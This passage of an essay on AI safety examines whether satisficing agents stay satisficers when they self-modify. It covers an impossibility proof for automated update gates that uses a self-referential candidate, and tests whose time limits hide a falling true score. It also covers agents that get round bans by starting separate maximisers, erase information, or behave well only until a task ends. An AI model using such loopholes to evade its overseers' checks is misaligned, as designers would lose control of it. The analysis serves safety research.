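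Weaver starts with smaller failures of trust. In one example, a machine is allowed to perform some action once it has established a statement A, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs. The assistant reasons in the same system S as the machine and reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within S, but still can't act on the report. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

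An obvious but incomplete repair is to let the machine treat "A is provable" as permission for anything that A permits. This handles the case of the assistant. But the machine might prove only "either A is true or A is provable", which should be enough, but the repair doesn't cover it because the machine can't tell which half holds. The machine might also prove that for each number n there is a proof of A(n), yet be unable to prove that A(n) holds for all n.

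Weaver's own remedy adds the concept of an assertible statement, meaning one that has a perfect rational justification. One may infer "A is assertible" from A, but generally not the reverse. With suitable axioms, the enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, which is a form of self-trust weaker than proving that they are all true. Weaver then adds a rule that if an agent may take an action given A, it may also take that action given "A is assertible". The agent can now act on the assistant's report, and can also act in the two awkward cases.

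Weaver restricts the logic to avoid paradoxes from sentences like "this sentence is not assertible". If every assertible statement were true, this sentence would produce a contradiction. If the logic assumed that the sentence either is or isn't assertible, the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible, which is nearly as bad. Weaver therefore gives up the general step from assertible to true and uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. He proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible.

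A successor is harder to approve than an assistant, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might make. One solution is to let the successor search for proofs but not act, which makes it an assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, Weaver suggests that this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

If the successor must be free to act, Weaver offers a construction of his own. Call G twofold assertible if it is assertible that G is assertible, and so on for higher numbers. The first agent acts only if it proves that its action makes G κ₁-fold assertible. Its successor has to prove the same for κ₂, the third agent for κ₃, and each number is one smaller than the last:

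κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end

The first agent knows that its successor will act only on a proof that the action makes G κ₂-fold assertible. Whatever the system proves is assertible, so it is assertible that G is κ₂-fold assertible. This extra layer makes G κ₁-fold assertible, which is what the first agent needed. All the agents reason in the same system, and in principle each has a slightly stricter rule for acting than the one before.

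No ordinary whole numbers fit this description. If κ₁ were 1,000, the sequence would reach zero after 1,000 steps and could not continue. The axioms are still consistent, because any single proof uses finitely many of them, and any finite number of them can all be true if κ₁ is large enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large, unspecified number. But the agent proves only that G is assertible many times over, with the number of times left indefinite, and never proves that it will achieve G.

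Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to remove the step in Löb's proof that goes from "S proves ψ" to "S proves that it proves ψ". The equivalent principle for beliefs is that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. The standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply this principle, and Ahrenbach argues that they become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. He drops the principle and requires only that when an agent believes something, its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows it.

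His agents can therefore believe something without believing that they believe it. He writes about knowledge and belief in general, but losing this self-knowledge would matter to an agent that had to predict a copy of itself. It might believe a plan was good enough and have no opinion on whether its copy would agree.

It is also doubtful that the escape works. Ahrenbach keeps the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent knows whatever the logic proves. Together, these rules lead to a contradiction if the logic can express the sentence "the agent doesn't know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, and then the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know it. But that is what the sentence states, so the logic has proved it, and by the second rule the agent does know it. Philosophers associate this argument with work by Richard Montague and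 David Kaplan in the 1960s. It doesn't use the principle that Ahrenbach drops. His formal proofs avoid the contradiction because they leave out self-referential sentences, which his agents were supposed to be able to handle.

### Trust without certainty

These agents require certainty. The satisficer's rule doesn't, because a successor's expected utility can reach the target even if the successor sometimes reasons badly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with the observation, made in 2013, that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve of successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, but satisficers would need separate results.

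Suppose a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips expects a successor to judge correctly nine times in ten and to make nothing when it judges wrongly. If the successor also has a target of 9, and only just reaches it when it judges correctly, its expected output is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 paperclips, which is too low for the satisficer to accept. The satisficer can accept a successor with a target of 10, because its expected output is at least 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the same assumptions.

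If that successor has the same doubts about the next agent, it will want that agent to have a target of about 11.1, and the one after that will need 12.3. After n generations the target is 9/0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 100 at the twenty-third generation. If 100 paperclips is the most that anyone can make, the sequence stops there. Uncertainty about a successor's reasoning gives an agent a reason to appoint one with a higher target than its own, as the coin toss did for Sally.

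The calculation is pessimistic, because a successor might do much better than its target requires, and a mistaken one might still make a few paperclips. It also assumes that the agent can quantify its trust in a reasoner more capable than itself. One natural way to get that number is to test the successor.

### No test accepts all and only the good successors

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automated gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates to an AI system. The gate might be a set of software tests, a model trained to score behaviour, or an automated reviewer. It must always finish and give an answer. Moser and colleagues call the gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

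Their proof uses a very simple measure of true performance. A program scores 1 if, when someone runs it on the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current agent, p, scores 0. The proposed update, q, works as follows:

- q submits its own code to the gate as a replacement for p.
- If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
- If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own complete code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and the gate has approved an update that is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has rejected a real improvement. Since the gate always either accepts or rejects, it makes one of these two mistakes.

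Moser and colleagues don't present the mathematics as new. Once the current agent is fixed, their theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. But their proof constructs an explicit candidate on which a given gate fails. The same method also defeats a gate with the easier job of picking one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Whatever generates the proposals can start the list with a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, then fill the rest with copies of p.

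Adding randomness to the gate doesn't get around the theorem. If a randomized gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every input, someone could calculate its exact probability of accepting each candidate and use that to build a deterministic gate that is always right, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. The theorem covers only computable procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

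Moser and colleagues don't discuss satisficers, but applying their theorem to satisficers takes only a short inference. When the current agent scores 0 and the only possible scores are 0 and 1, "better than the current agent" and "reaches a target of 1" are the same condition. More generally, the proof requires only that one possible behaviour falls below the target and another reaches it. So no automated test will let a satisficer accept every successor that is good enough and reject all others, unless every program meets the target or none does.

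A satisficer needs such a test less than an agent that always seeks improvement does. It doesn't have to find every good successor, so it can use a gate that rejects many of them. One such gate accepts an update only if it comes with a proof, in a sound system, that the update is a real improvement. Moser and colleagues give the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises expected utility. They show that a gate of this kind must reject infinitely many real improvements. For a satisficer, the proof would have to show that the successor meets the target. If the gate rejected every successor, the satisficer could stay as it was, provided it was already good enough.

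The gate would favour successors whose merits are easy to prove, such as a program that just presses the button. It wouldn't make the satisficer more selective about anything besides the target, so a program that provably presses the button and then starts on the cream cheese would pass just as easily.

### Tests with a time limit

The impossibility disappears if the gate measures less. Suppose it runs each candidate for at most T steps, considers a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time allowed for producing each one. It can then run every candidate and pick one that scores better within the time limit, if there is one. The troublesome candidate no longer causes difficulty, because it has to run the gate as part of its own program. The gate may spend up to T steps on each candidate, so it takes more than T steps in total, and the troublesome candidate runs out of time and scores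 0.

But this guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. The starting agent can solve every one of an even number of tasks, but always too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast at one more task and unable to do another. With ten tasks the series runs like this:

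| Updates so far | Tasks solved in time (measured score) | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks solved in all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The loss goes undetected because the gate counts only successes that come within the time limit. This happens even though nothing in the example tries to deceive the gate and no program refers to itself. A longer test would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for routine updates and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if whatever proposes the updates adapted to that schedule.

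In this example, a satisficer can trust a test result that meets its target. Suppose the target is five tasks. The time limit can only hide successes, so the true score is never below the measured score. Any successor that solves five tasks in the test can therefore solve at least five. By contrast, an agent that required each update to be an improvement would have been wrong five times in a row.

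The satisficer may still replace itself with a worse agent. The original agent solves all ten tasks but scores 0 on the test, so a satisficer that relied on the test would conclude that it was failing and might switch to the last agent in the table, which solves only five. The satisficer is also protected only if the test never overstates a successor's ability. If a successor could raise its score by memorising the answers, a score of five would not guarantee that it could solve any of the tasks.

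### Successors that can no longer learn

Memorising answers is an extreme case of a more general problem. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) examines agents that learn from data and can change how they learn. Its main result concerns capacity, which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

Suppose an agent has ten examples, each with a different number and a yes-or-no label, and considers only rules of the form "yes above some cut-off, no below it". These rules can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. If one of them fits all ten examples, that is some evidence that it will also fit the eleventh. If the agent instead considers a set of rules that can produce all 1,024 labellings, some rule will fit however the examples are labelled, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the eleventh.

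An agent that can rewrite itself may have a reason to move from the first kind of family to the second. Enlarging its family of models can improve the fit to the data it has, so if its utility depends on that fit, each enlargement looks worthwhile. The paper proves that when capacity can grow without limit, changes that raise utility can make a learnable task unlearnable. The agent keeps a guarantee of reliable learning for any source of data if and only if a single upper limit on capacity covers every model it can reach by modifying itself. The paper therefore proposes that the agent accept a change only if it improves performance on data the agent did not learn from and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data.

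The paper is about agents that pursue higher utility, and a satisficer that has reached its target has no such reason to keep enlarging its models. But it has no objection to enlarging them either, and a target based on past data is easy to meet in the wrong way, by memorizing the answers. If the target is nine correct answers out of ten known examples, the satisficer would accept a table that stores all ten answers. With enough entries, such a table can reproduce any labelling, so a capacity limit suited to ten examples would rule it out despite its perfect score.

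## Does an upper limit on expected utility keep an agent from becoming a maximiser?

A satisficer can accept a maximiser as its successor because its rule sets no upper limit on expected utility. The doubly bounded satisficer has an upper limit, so it rejects a maximiser of U that would push expected utility above that limit. Armstrong proposed this agent in 2017 as a counterexample to the idea that almost every self-modifying agent becomes a maximiser. He defined it in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* and gave his main example in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*.

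### Preferences that go in a circle

In the example, an agent has three acts worth 0, 5 and 10, and it wants expected utility to lie strictly between 4 and 6. One act, selected at random with equal probability, becomes unavailable, and the agent takes one of the other two. A pure policy, which involves no randomising, specifies a choice for each of the three pairs that could remain, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure policies.

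| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |

Only the two policies that average 5 are acceptable. One prefers 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 0, and the other reverses all three preferences. Both sets of preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's driver. Neither policy maximises any utility function, because a utility function would rank the three acts. The other six policies do correspond to rankings, but their averages all fall outside the acceptable range.

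Randomising complicates this, because the agent could take the 5 whenever it is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10, which also averages 5. A maximiser would do the same if it assigned utility 1 to the act worth 5 and utility 0 to the other two, and broke ties by tossing a coin. But its utility function gives it no reason to break ties that way. It would average 3.33 if it always chose the 0 in a tie, and 6.67 if it always chose the 10. So the doubly bounded satisficer can appoint a maximiser here if it also fixes the maximiser's tie-breaking rule.

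Armstrong's earlier post allows for something similar when the agent's world involves no chance. The agent can then turn itself into a maximiser of a new utility function that equals 1 when U is inside the range and 0 otherwise. Armstrong claimed only that the agent doesn't become a maximiser "directly".

When outcomes are partly random, an agent that keeps its expected utility within a set range may still have to act like a maximiser, depending on where the range lies. Suppose two numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent picks one of them as its utility, U. Picking at random gives an average of 1/2, and always picking the larger number gives 2/3, the highest possible average. An agent with a narrow range around 2/3 must therefore behave almost exactly like a maximiser of U.

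For a range in between, Armstrong suggests picking the larger number when both are above 1/2 and picking at random otherwise. No utility function produces this policy, because it picks 0.9 over 0.6 but chooses at random between 0.3 and either of them. Armstrong gives the policy's average as 19/48, which is lower than picking at random would achieve. The correct figure is 25/48. Although no maximiser would follow this policy, a range around 25/48 still allows some maximisers. For example, a maximiser that only wants a number above about 0.044, and tosses a coin when both numbers or neither qualify, has the same average.

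### When the agent has to change

With acts worth 0, 5 and 10, the doubly bounded satisficer can leave itself unchanged. It can wait to see which two acts remain, take the 5 if it is there, and toss a coin between the 0 and the 10 if it isn't. Its expected utility is then 5 in every case.

Armstrong then changes the values to 0, 4 and 11. The two circular policies still average 5, and the other six pure policies still miss the range. But if 11 is removed, no choice or mixture of 0 and 4 is worth more than 4, and even 4 is outside the range. Armstrong concludes that the agent would want to modify itself, if only to deal with this pair. Before 11 is removed, it could install the policy of taking 0 from 0 and 4, 4 from 4 and 11, and 11 from 0 and 11. The average of these three results is inside the range, although none of the results is.

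This example is weaker than it looks, because the agent needs to change itself only if it might take the 0 when only 0 and 4 remain. If it stays as it is and takes the 4, its overall average is acceptable. It chooses a mixture worth between 4 and 6 from each of the other pairs, so the average lies between 4 and 5.33. But an agent that only distinguishes results inside the range from results outside it could take the 0, because it regards 0 and 4 as equally bad.

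A stronger example has two acts worth 0 and one worth 15. One time in three, only the acts worth 0 remain. When the 15 is available, the unchanged agent chooses a mixture worth less than 6, so its overall average is always below 4. To bring that average into the range, a successor must average between 6 and 9 when the 15 is available. A maximiser of U would take the 15 every time and average 10 overall, so the agent rejects it. It can accept another doubly bounded satisficer with a range of 6 to 9, much as Sally could solve her problem by raising her target.

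An upper limit can therefore make an agent less stable than an ordinary satisficer, because the limit can force the agent to settle for too little. Armstrong told a commenter that the design is "highly unstable" and will usually turn itself into something else very fast.

### Reasons not to know

Learning something can leave an agent worse off, but not if the agent can modify itself beforehand, because it can then turn itself into an agent that ignores the information.

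Suppose the agent can't tell which act is which among the acts worth 0, 0 and 15 from the earlier example. Any act it picks has an expected utility of 5, so it is satisfied. If it were to learn the values before choosing, it would expect an average utility below 4. Armstrong describes an agent that erases this kind of information so that its successor will be inclined to choose at random.

Armstrong also considers acceptable sets with a gap in the middle. Suppose an agent accepts an expected utility from 0 to 2 or from 8 to 10. It is about to see a coin toss, and it knows that it will choose something worth 1 after heads and something worth 9 after tails. Both results are acceptable, but before the toss their average is 5, which isn't, so the agent would rather not see the coin. An unbroken range doesn't cause this problem, because any mixture of acceptable results is also acceptable. The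 agent then has trouble only if it might learn something that leaves it with no acceptable option.

A commenter worried that the agent would go further and deceive itself, for example by consulting a news source that always favours the plan it already has. Armstrong replied that the agent can't expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction, because the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal its present belief. But it can influence how spread out those later beliefs are. In his example, an agent wants its confidence in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a videotape would show whether the claim is true. If its confidence is already 0.5, it shouldn't watch the tape. If its confidence is 0.3, it could ask an unreliable witness to watch the tape and describe it vaguely. That might give it a 20% chance of ending at 0.5 and an 80% chance of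 ending at 0.25, which still averages 0.3.

The commenter then suggested that the agent could rewrite itself to trust the biased source. Armstrong replied that the agent would have to make this decision while it was still unbiased, so it would foresee the actual results of acting on bad information. The same realistic forecasting stops the chess program from awarding itself a utility of 1.

Once inside the range, the agent might also switch itself off to stay there, as might a satisficer that must never drop below its target. One commenter wondered whether this might be an advantage if people want an AI that limits itself.

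### Extreme plans that still fit the range

An upper limit on expected utility doesn't rule out extreme plans, because an agent can mix an extreme plan with a wasteful one and bring the average back into the range. Armstrong conceded this, though he found the design intuitive because the most extreme plans tend to have dangerous side effects and an upper limit seems to exclude them.

In the game with acts worth 0, 5 and 10, a maximiser of U averages 8.33 and a minimiser averages 1.67. The agent could toss a coin to decide which to install, for an expected utility of 5. The upper limit therefore rules out installing a maximiser with certainty but allows a 50% chance of installing one. This could be disastrous when the utility depends on a real quantity. For example, an agent asked to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level could do so on average by randomising between an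 ice age and runaway warming.

One commenter suggested limiting the variance of U as well as its expectation. This would exclude most coin tosses between extremes, but an agent can also waste resources predictably. If U counts the paperclips that exist at the end, the agent could turn a continent into paperclip factories and then melt down all but nine of the paperclips, which would give U an expectation of 9 and a variance close to zero.

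Another objection was that the agent would acquire intelligence and resources without end to make its chance of staying in the range 99.999% instead of 99.9%. Armstrong replied that the agent could do this but wouldn't have to, because the range applies to an expectation. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a 90% chance of getting 1 and a 10% chance of getting nothing has an expected utility of 0.9, which is inside it, so the agent doesn't have to make success more likely. Allowing for faulty sensors or mistakes in its own calculations may lower the chance of success to 89%, but 0.89 is also inside the range.

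That answers the claim that the agent *must* gather resources, but Armstrong admitted that people had hoped for the same half-hearted effort from satisficers. Both agents may make a modest effort, and both may do something drastic. (If 1 is the most the agent can get, his range of 0.8 to 1 has no effective upper limit, and the agent is an ordinary satisficer.)

The range, like a target, doesn't restrict anything that U leaves out, so the agent can still press the button and then install a cream-cheese maximiser.

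### Passing an aspiration from step to step

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents around goals of this kind, which it calls aspirations. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an algorithm that meets such goals over many steps.

Their agent tracks one or more quantities, called evaluation metrics, and adds up the changes in each until the task ends. More of a metric isn't necessarily better. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives global mean temperature, a client's body mass and the position of the agent's right thumb as examples. The aspiration is a set of acceptable expected totals. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any combination, for at most €1 each.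 The set must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable, so the set can't have gaps.

The agent has a model of its world, in which every task ends after a limited number of steps and no situation occurs twice. With a single metric, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Before starting, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could get from each situation and after each act.
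2. In each situation, it picks a candidate act by any method it likes. If the act would lead to too high or too low a total, the agent randomises between it and an act that errs in the other direction.
3. Once it has acted and seen the result, it moves its aspiration to the corresponding part of what is now possible, narrowing it if necessary, and repeats step 2.

Armstrong's agent lacked the last step. With the acts worth 0, 4 and 11 and an aspiration of 4 to 6, the removal of an act can be treated as the world's first move. Before the removal, the possible averages run from 1.33 to 8.67, and the middle of the aspiration, 5, is halfway between them. After the removal, the new aspiration is therefore centred halfway between the values of the two remaining acts.

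| Acts left | Aspiration after the removal |
|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 and 11 | 6.5 to 8.5 |
| 0 and 11 | 4.5 to 6.5 |

The three lower limits average 4 and the three upper limits average 6, so an agent that meets its new aspiration in each case meets the original one overall. The pair that defeated Armstrong's agent is no longer a problem, because this agent wants only 1 to 3 from it. It can average 1 by taking the 0 three times in four and the 4 otherwise. It doesn't have to modify itself, since its policy already includes the change of aspiration.

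Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm always meets a feasible aspiration in expectation if the agent's model of the world is correct. With several metrics, the agent needs one more reference policy than there are metrics, and the policies' results must surround a point inside the aspiration. For two metrics, the results of three policies form a triangle, and the agent can reach any point in it by mixing the policies. There is no proof of how long it takes to find suitable policies. In simulations with one to eight metrics, the average number of attempts was always less than 2d + 1, where d is the number of metrics.

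An ordinary satisficer is a special case in which the aspiration runs from a target up to the highest possible total, but it may not remain one. Suppose an agent with a target of 5 faces acts worth 0, 4 and 11, so its initial aspiration is 5 to 8.67. If the acts worth 0 and 11 remain, the algorithm gives it a new aspiration of about 6.4 to 10.1. The agent began with no effective upper limit but now has one, so it can no longer choose the act worth 11 with certainty, as a satisficer could.

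### Choosing among the policies that are left

The candidate act in step 2 can be any act, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to make the agent safer. The agent can favour acts that keep the variance of the total low, or acts close to a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

Dima and colleagues also propose a measure called disordering potential, which is the most unpredictability an agent could cause from a given situation. If the agent has eight acts that each lead for certain to a different final outcome, its disordering potential is 3 bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. If it has only one such act, its disordering potential is zero. An agent that favours low disordering potential will tend to avoid situations in which it, or a fault inside it, could throw its surroundings into disorder. They relate this loosely to the problem of power-seeking.

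They advise against strictly optimising any of these measures. The agent should instead draw its candidate at random, favouring safer acts, because a random act is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

A criterion that sounds cautious can also have odd effects. Suppose an agent must finish the week with exactly 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it keeps the number of apples it still needs as close as possible to the middle of the range it can still achieve, it picks six on each of the first two days. If it keeps each day's change as small as possible, it does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and then has to pick six on each of the last two days. SatisfIA's members found both effects in their own simple measures, which look only one step ahead, whereas disordering potential takes the whole future into account.

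### Could the agent change its own aspiration?

The theorem covers an agent that keeps running the algorithm and whose aspiration can change at each step, but only by the fixed procedure. It doesn't cover an agent that can overwrite the aspiration or replace the algorithm. SatisfIA assumes that designers hard-code the decision algorithm rather than leave it to a learning process.

One can add self-modification by treating "install this successor" as another act, whose expected total depends on what the successor will do. By the theorem, an exact copy that inherits the current aspiration will meet it, so the design is reflectively consistent. A copy that returned to the *original* aspiration might fail, because it would be in the position of Armstrong's agent. The design isn't reflectively stable, however, because very different successors can also be acceptable.

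For example, before the removal in the game with acts worth 0, 4 and 11, installing a maximiser is worth 8.67 and installing a minimiser is worth 1.33. Suppose the first is the candidate act and the second is the act that balances it. The algorithm gives the candidate the highest probability that the aspiration allows. With an aspiration of 4 to 6 this is 7/11, since

7/11 × 8.67 + 4/11 × 1.33 = 6

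The agent would then turn itself into a maximiser nearly two times in three and still satisfy its aspiration in expectation. The safety criteria might make this candidate unlikely, but the guarantee doesn't exclude it.

Another loophole is that the metrics count only what happens before the task ends, so a successor that behaves perfectly until then and does anything at all afterwards is acceptable. In this respect it resembles the near-optimiser that worked for 917 steps and then stopped.

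SatisfIA's members have recognised part of the problem. They noted that an agent might cause other agents to maximise something, so a rule against maximising would have to forbid this too. They connected the question with reflective stability but left it outside the project's scope at the time. A rule that also forbade causing others to maximise would be close to the ban Armstrong had considered for satisficers.

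### From aspirations to soft maximisation

Heitzig published the fifth post in SatisfIA's series on aspirations in July 2024 and has since worked on a different kind of agent. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) give an AI system the objective of increasing people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. A person who can choose any of k goals and be certain of achieving it has log₂ k bits of power. Goals they can't reliably achieve count for less, and the objective gives extra weight to people who have little power. The system doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals.

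The system pursues this objective softly, which means that it usually takes better acts but sometimes takes worse ones. It scores each act with a negative number Q, where values closer to zero are better, and chooses the act with a probability proportional to

(−Q)^(−β)

If two acts score −1 and −2 and β is 3, the system is eight times as likely to choose the better act as the other. As β increases, the system approaches a strict maximiser, so Heitzig and Potham keep β finite to avoid the risks of over-optimisation. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive a similar objective from a list of axioms and argue that it gives the system reasons to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes.

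Only the upper limit on expected utility gave Armstrong's agent a reason to reject a maximiser of its own utility function, and soft maximisation has no such limit. If a soft maximiser could replace itself with a strict maximiser of the same objective, the successor would score at least as high as the original under the soft maximiser's formula. The system would therefore be more likely to make the change than to stay the same, or equally likely if the two scores were equal.

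## Can satisficing be made into a safer design?

People who propose satisficing as a safety measure hope that an agent with a limited target will use modest means. In *Defining a limited satisficer* (March 2015), Armstrong described the agent many people have in mind as one that makes the least effort needed to achieve its goal, disturbs the outside world no more than necessary, and accepts failure if success would require major disruption.

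A target alone doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent can still pursue it by any means, including building a successor that doesn't satisfice. Designers therefore have to add something that still works after the agent rewrites itself or builds a successor, since a restriction the agent can drop at its next step limits its behavior only until then.

### Banning the change

The most direct addition is a ban on becoming a maximiser, which Armstrong considered in 2011. If the ban covers only the agent's own code, the agent can write a separate program that maximises U and start it on another computer. Its own code stays the same, and it meets its target as soon as it can expect the program to do well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats this as the obvious objection to satisficing, and its *New paper* (2015) says that maximising can be an extremely effective way to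 satisfice.

A wider ban would forbid the agent from building a maximiser anywhere. The agent could still persuade a person to build one, pay a company to do it, or publish a design and wait. A ban on *causing* a maximiser to exist would cover these cases, but almost everything an agent does slightly changes the chance that somebody builds one. The designer would have to set a limit on this influence, and the agent could go right up to it.

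The ban is also hard to define. A successor that always takes the second-best option isn't a maximiser, but may be just as dangerous. A satisficer whose target only the best option can meet behaves exactly like a maximiser, and there is no obvious point at which a rising target becomes unacceptable. A ban on maximisers of U also lets the agent press its button and then install a maximiser of cream cheese. Even with a precise definition, no program can recognise every program that behaves in the forbidden way, for the same reason that no test can accept all and only the good successors.

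A workable ban would therefore have to list what is allowed. For example, it might let the agent install only an exact copy of itself. The copy would inherit the ban, without which even a harmless successor could then build a maximiser. But the list would also have to cover separate machines, and the agent would need some way to tell which of its ordinary actions will lead to a new machine.

A satisficer is at least easier to restrain than a maximiser. Omohundro expected a machine to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve, and a maximiser loses expected utility by respecting one. A satisficer with another acceptable option loses nothing by its own standard, so it will exploit a loophole in a ban on self-improvement only if its tie-breaking rule selects that option. This advantage disappears when the ban rules out every acceptable option. If Sally may install only exact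 copies of herself, she can't reach her target in the game show, and the designer has to decide what she does then.

### Changing only for a strict gain

A milder rule lets the agent modify itself only when it gains something from the change. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) adopts this rule for maximisers. If several options tie for the highest value and one keeps the present policy, the agent takes that one. Hibbard proves that an optimal agent with this rule never modifies itself, assuming that it can calculate every value exactly and that it interacts with the environment only through its perceptions and actions.

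The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history the agent takes an act *a* and replaces its policy π* with a different policy π′. By the rule, this must be worth strictly more than taking *a* and keeping π*.
2. Both options start with the same act, so the same perceptions follow with the same probabilities. If π′ is worth more on average, it must be worth more after at least one of those perceptions.
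3. The utility of that step is the same under both policies. So what π′ chooses next must be worth more than what π* chooses next.
4. But π* always chooses the option with the highest value, so nothing can be worth more.

A satisficer using this rule would need a definition of "gain". If a gain is an increase in expected U, the rule is counterproductive, because a satisficer that expects to make 9 paperclips would gain 91 by installing a maximiser that expects to make 100. Hibbard's agent has no such gains available because it already takes the best option, which a satisficer routinely doesn't.

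The rule works better if a change counts as a gain only when it makes an unacceptable prospect acceptable. A satisficer that expects to reach its target without modifying itself will then leave itself alone, which stops idle drift completely. The satisficer with a 1% chance per step of adopting some permanent new design would now have no chance of doing so, as long as its prospects stayed good.

It doesn't stop Sally in the game show, who misses her target if she stays as she is. The proof fails for her at step 4, because after winning the toss she may not take the best option.

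An agent can be in Sally's position without a game show if it doubts its own abilities. Suppose a satisficer with a target of 9 thinks its later self has an 80% chance of finding a plan worth 11 paperclips, and will otherwise make none. It expects 8.8 paperclips on average. A maximiser would search for longer and have a 95% chance, for an average of 10.45. Becoming a maximiser is therefore a strict gain, so the rule allows it. The rule protects an agent that is confident of reaching its target, and designers could make that confidence more likely by setting the target well below what the agent can do.

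Hibbard's result also concerns only the agent's own policy. A satisficer that leaves its own code unchanged but starts a separate maximiser has obeyed the rule, just as it would have obeyed the narrowest ban. To cover ordinary acts, the rule would need a default, such as doing nothing, that the agent could depart from only to reach its target. The agent would then take fewer unnecessary acts, but when it had to act, it could still choose any acceptable means.

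### Judging the agent by its effects

Armstrong's 2015 criteria avoid the problem of defining a maximiser by describing how much difference an agent makes to others. He used "satisficer" informally to mean an agent that achieves a goal without making huge changes to the universe. *Limited satisficer* is a clearer name for such an agent.

For many goals v, an agent that maximises v should gain little by changing the limited satisficer's goal to v or by trading with it. The maximiser should also learn little about the future from the limited satisficer's existence, and should expect about as much v with it as without it. Armstrong added that a limited satisficer for u should not effectively help a maximiser of u, effectively resist a minimiser of u, or have a large impact for a small gain in u.

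These criteria apply to successors even though they don't mention them. A satisficer that turned itself into a maximiser of u would greatly help any other maximiser of u and do all it could to fight a minimiser of u. A satisficer that left itself unchanged but built a separate maximiser of u would have the same effect, so an agent that met the criteria could not take either step.

An ordinary satisficer doesn't meet them. A commenter pointed out that it may be placid above its target, but will use all its resources to fight back if a minimiser of u pushes it below. Armstrong replied that he wanted to exclude this behaviour, and that he didn't have a fixed target in mind. People who imagine a satisficer look at what can be achieved and how hard it is, then choose a target to suit. He wanted to automate that step too, so that the agent would settle for less when more became difficult. This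 is close to Simon's adjustable aspiration level.

Another commenter suggested that the agent should consider options in rough order of effort and harm. To keep a room properly lit, it would consider adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun almost never. This would give a satisficer a sensible tie-breaking rule, but it isn't clear where self-modification belongs in the order. Changing one line of code might take less effort than adjusting the curtains, which would put it first. It should come very late if the order takes into account everything the successor will go on to do, but only an agent that could foresee those acts would know to put it there.

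The suggestion also works only if harm takes extra effort. A third commenter noted that "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" might take hardly more effort than "make 10 paperclips". The agent may then do whichever it finds first. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he wanted to penalise such side effects directly.

### A designer and a verifier

Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) tries to turn the criteria into a design. Let u be the goal the finished agent will receive, and let v be almost any other goal.

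1. A designer wants u to be high and v to be low, but doesn't know what u and v are. It knows only that u has an upper limit that is easy to approach. All it can do is write a satisficer with a blank space for the goal.
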